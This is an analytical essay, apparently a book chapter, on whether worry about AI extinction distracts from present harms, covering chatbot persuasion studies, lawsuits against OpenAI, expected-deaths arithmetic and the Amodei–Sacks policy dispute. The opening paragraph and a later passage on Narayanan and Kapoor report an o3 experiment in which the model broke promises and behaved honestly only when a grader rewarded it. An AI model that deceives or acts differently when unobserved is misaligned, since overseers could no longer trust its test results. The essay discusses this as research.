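The late version of o3 was also easy to steer in one sense, since it broke its promise in only 9 per cent of runs once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. But good behaviour that depends on the grader may not continue when the model predicts that nobody is grading, or when the grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. This gives some support to Carlsmith's worry about retraining systems that lie, although the experiment did not involve a power-seeking model.

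General-purpose AI therefore weakens two reasons for thinking that present harms will stay recoverable: that the machine does not model the people correcting it, and that it can do only one thing. Other reasons remain, since people still run the data centres, the models still fail at much long and open-ended work, and no known model has tried to take power and come close to succeeding. But these reasons depend on current systems and the people around them, so they could change more quickly than the limits that the rules of Go set on a Go-playing program.

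### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much difference this makes. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

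A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

In the experiments, tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about each participant added less than one point, which contradicts a common fear about personal data. Training models to persuade raised their effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because the target was persuasion rather than truth. The models made more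 claims, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30 per cent of the factual claims that the researchers checked were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, but in real life most people would not choose to spend several minutes arguing with a political chatbot about farm subsidies. The study also measured opinions on issues, which are easier to change than votes. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* on tests of chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

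These effects are larger than most that researchers have found for feeds, although the studies measured different things. But a feed can reach people who only wanted to see their friends' photos. A company that owned both a popular feed and a popular chatbot would have less need to choose between reach and persuasive power.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Chatbot companies have also begun to face the accusations that parents and states brought against Instagram. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces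 more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

These are allegations, and even a verdict for the states would not show how common the harm is. But many people are potentially at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have got good advice from it. But if ChatGPT responded badly to one in a hundred of them, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

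The legal arguments will differ from those about Instagram. ChatGPT composes its own replies instead of showing users' posts, so OpenAI may find Section 230 harder to use as a defence. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death.

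### Good enough to cause trouble

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks AI can destabilize a society without being better than people at anything, provided it is adequate, cheap, fast and available everywhere. Tufekci calls this "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" and thinks people miss the main danger when they fear superintelligence or compare AI with the best humans. Torment Nexus' *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* describes Tufekci's 2025 talk on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and relies on a summary by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman.

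The argument depends on institutions using effort as evidence. Employers read a tailored cover letter as a sign of interest because it used to take hours to write, and nobody could write one for every vacancy. Suppose 20 of 100 possible applicants really want a job. If 16 of them and only four of the other 80 write a careful letter, 80 per cent of the careful letters come from people who want the job. Software doesn't have to write brilliant letters to change this. If it lets all 100 people produce a careful one in a minute, the share falls to 20 per cent, and a careful letter is no longer evidence of interest.

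Employers then look for another way to choose, and Tufekci expects many to fall back on the prestige of an applicant's university or on personal connections. That would be worse for talented people who have neither. Breaking a flawed selection method does not automatically produce a better one, and finding a replacement can be expensive. Tufekci compares AI to the printing press, which many people expected to strengthen the Church, and to the car, which they judged by whether it was faster than a horse. In both cases the largest effects came from changes in institutions and cities that few had predicted.

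Historical comparisons can't show that AI will be as disruptive, but there is some direct evidence for the mechanism. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job before language models spread, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert used a model fitted to these data to estimate what would happen if written applications stopped conveying any information about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

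Tufekci makes the same kind of argument about general-purpose AI that Domingos made about narrow AI. In both arguments, machines cause trouble because people rely on them, or on habits the machines undermine, before anyone has adjusted. Tufekci's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or machines with hidden goals. People can also usually notice and repair this kind of damage. A university that no longer trusts essays can return to supervised or oral exams, though it will have to pay staff to run them.

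## Does worry about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many other critics share Tufekci's view that fear of superintelligence leads people to overlook the damage AI is already doing. *Nature* titled a 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, even an accurate warning about extinction can do harm by taking attention and money from people who need help now.

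### The case that extinction is a distraction

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are serious, but object to the outsized resources that go to hypothetical superintelligence while powerful systems already in use need governing.

They blame this partly on a method of setting priorities. Many people who work on existential risk multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, and count all future generations in that value. With enough future people, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. Present harms then always rank lower, "because one framework is designed to override the other".

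Loi and colleagues also think the subject of extinction suits AI companies. The companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore look responsible by paying for research on extinction, without paying for the harm its products do now. Other critics add that warning that software could end the world also advertises its power.

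*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to poorer countries. It argues that wealthy groups in the global North decided extinction was the most important risk, even though misinformation was doing damage in places such as Kenya before language models existed.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued, more practically, that researchers and officials have limited resources and should spend most of their time on urgent harms, because dangerous AI seemed remote. It relied on signs that progress was slowing, and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research as well as an ordinary technician. That premise held for little more than a year, until METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Present harms may still deserve more money, but the argument for it can no longer assume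 that dangerous AI is remote.

### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

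Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

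The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

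The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted the results for false positives. After that, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

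This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make ordinary readers worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about the people AlgorithmWatch has in mind, because foundations have fixed budgets and parliaments have a fixed number of sitting days. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The ratings are crude too, since participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, which is hard to reconcile with extinction meaning the death of everyone.

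### Money, headlines and laws

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. They give no comparable figure for research on present harms, and even a large gap would not prove that AI safety drew money away from that research. A donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, not help for people whom a welfare agency had falsely accused.

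The evidence on news coverage has the same weakness. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarming stories about AI often take up existential themes. We can't tell from this whether editors dropped stories about biased software to make room for them.

Legislators have often dealt with catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and loss of control.

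In the United States, action on present harms has arguably gone further than action on extinction risk. Meta agreed to its settlement over young users in August 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for AI development to slow down. Amodei's warning met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) calls "political intransigence in Washington". Eleven weeks later, there were still no new laws, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). California has only proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

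Talk of extinction has not stopped governments and courts from acting on present harms. It may still have drawn talented researchers and some money away from work on those harms, but nobody has the figures to test that.

### The opposite complaint

Other people worry that attention to present harms leads to neglect of a much larger danger. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics who call extinction speculative therefore also need to show that it is improbable enough to ignore.

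Experience with present harms can also lead people to expect every AI problem to be slowly corrected, as Michigan's was, and so to put off precautions against an irreversible one.

A Brookings article reports that governments focused on AI safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, a change it describes as welcome. But there is no more data on whether present harms caused this shift than on whether worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms.

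### Eight million expected deaths

Price's principle is often put into numbers by calculating expected deaths, which means multiplying the number of possible deaths by their probability. Suppose AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

expected deaths = 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Eight million deaths is almost seven times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. But that figure is an average over possible futures, and in this example either no one dies or 8 billion people do.

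To choose a policy, a government also needs to know how much of the risk the policy would remove:

expected lives saved = risk × share of the risk removed × 8 billion

Suppose a safety programme would remove 1 per cent of the risk, while the same money spent on hospitals would certainly save 50,000 people.

| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected lives saved by the safety programme |
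|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median answer in a survey of machine-learning researchers | 4,000,000 |
| 0.38% | Typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament | 304,000 |
| 0.1% | The example above | 80,000 |
| 0.01% | A hypothetical sceptic | 8,000 |

The safety programme does better than the hospitals in the first three rows and worse in the last. The two are equal when the risk is 0.0625 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk well enough to say whether it is above or below that. The share of the risk that the programme would remove is just as uncertain. If it removed only 0.1 per cent, the risk would have to be above 0.625 per cent for the programme to do better, and the superforecasters' figure would no longer be high enough.

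Counting future generations changes the result. With the 10^16 future lives in the earlier example from Bostrom, the original programme comes out ahead of the hospitals if the chance of extinction is more than one in 2 billion. No conceivable evidence could show that the risk is lower than that, so the calculation would favour the programme whatever the evidence, and AlgorithmWatch is right to object to that.

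But its objection doesn't apply to the first two rows of the table, which count only people alive today. Someone who gives no weight to future generations still has a strong reason to care about a 5 per cent risk. A better objection to those rows is that they count only deaths. The 40,000 people falsely accused in Michigan add very little to such a count, although the state violated their rights.

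### Resilience instead of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not do this calculation at all. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, AI will change the world, but over decades, and people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they are reporting personal judgements. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI to that of the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then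 ruled out an impact. The true risk from AI may also turn out to be zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that could reduce the uncertainty.

In the meantime they recommend resilience, which means acting before a disaster to make harm from shocks less likely and less severe. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They call such policies "no regret" because they help whichever view of AI is correct.

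They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring a licence to build powerful models or banning the release of models that anyone can download. If a few companies controlled all the best models, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The policy would also concentrate power, which they consider a more likely danger than a machine seizing power.

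The figures in the table above differ by a factor of 500, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about probabilities. But their own advice relies on a probability, even though they decline to name one. They advise governments to promote competition, including through open release of models, and concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice is good only if a superintelligence is unlikely, or far enough away for governments to change course.

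Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly flawed system, such as a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, to fail early tests. The o3 experiment poses a problem for this argument, because a model that has learned to do what its grader rewards may pass the tests and behave differently later. Narayanan and Kapoor expected some deception and regard it as an engineering problem where developers have the advantage that they can examine a model's internal workings. They and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much that advantage would help against a very capable model.

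### Remedies for both problems

Several researchers have tried to end the quarrel. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing researchers into two camps was a mistake, and that the connections between their concerns deserved more attention. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the assessment of each risk, such as how likely an AI is to escape control, from the politics of risk, such as who gains when people talk about it. They warned that if the two sides kept fighting, society might manage neither kind of risk.

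Their distinction answers part of the distraction argument. Even if companies benefit from warnings about extinction, the warnings could be true.

Agreement on remedies may be easier to reach than agreement on probabilities.

| Remedy | Use against present harms | Use against a species-level risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows when the same error keeps recurring | Gives early warning of deception or loss of control |
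| Outside audits | Can find a bad target, such as cost in place of illness | Can test whether a model could evade its developers' controls |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Discourages smaller accidents, but cannot work after extinction |
| Appeals and human review | Corrects false accusations | Very little |
| Limits on training new models | Very little | Gives safety research time to catch up |
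| Open release of models | Increases competition and helps outside researchers | Makes things worse, since nobody can recall a dangerous model |

The first three rows serve both aims only if somebody designs them to. An auditor who checks whether a language model could help build a biological weapon will not discover that a hospital's software underestimates how ill Black patients are.

### Amodei and Sacks

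The latest argument about remedies began on 30 November 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed testers would also examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and that the government could block a training run. The tests would not cover wrongful decisions or lost jobs.

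David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models could not. Whether his criticism is fair depends on how widely the law would apply. Amodei's proposal covers frontier models, which few start-ups train. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, so pressure to extend the rules seems likely.

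Sacks shares AlgorithmWatch's suspicion of the companies' motives, but he objects to the burden on small firms and does not mention neglected victims. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who is on the opposite side politically from Sacks, has a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay in September with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and argued that the essay's proposals all benefited Anthropic. He believes that Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that it was not strong enough to delay selling shares to the public.

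Karpf also doubted that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent. Bank supervisors can do this work because the government requires banks to admit them. Without such a requirement, Karpf expected evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Amodei's November plan would partly meet this objection by making the evaluators a legal requirement.

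Anthropic's behaviour gives some support to each side. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which is expensive for a company racing its competitors. AlgorithmWatch's claim that extinction does not threaten business models is therefore too strong. But Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new model to build its successor, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends writing into law. The newspaper links the difference to pressure from investors.

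Amodei and Sacks do agree on one remedy, legal liability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the AI companies in September to slow down if they wanted to, and argued that product liability already disciplined them better than an approval process would. Amodei also wants new rules, but says following them should not protect a company from lawsuits.

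From 9 December 2026, the European Union will extend strict product liability to software. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a false accusation of fraud would probably fall outside them. Payouts are also limited in practice, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion in November, and it could lose no more than that however many people an accident killed.
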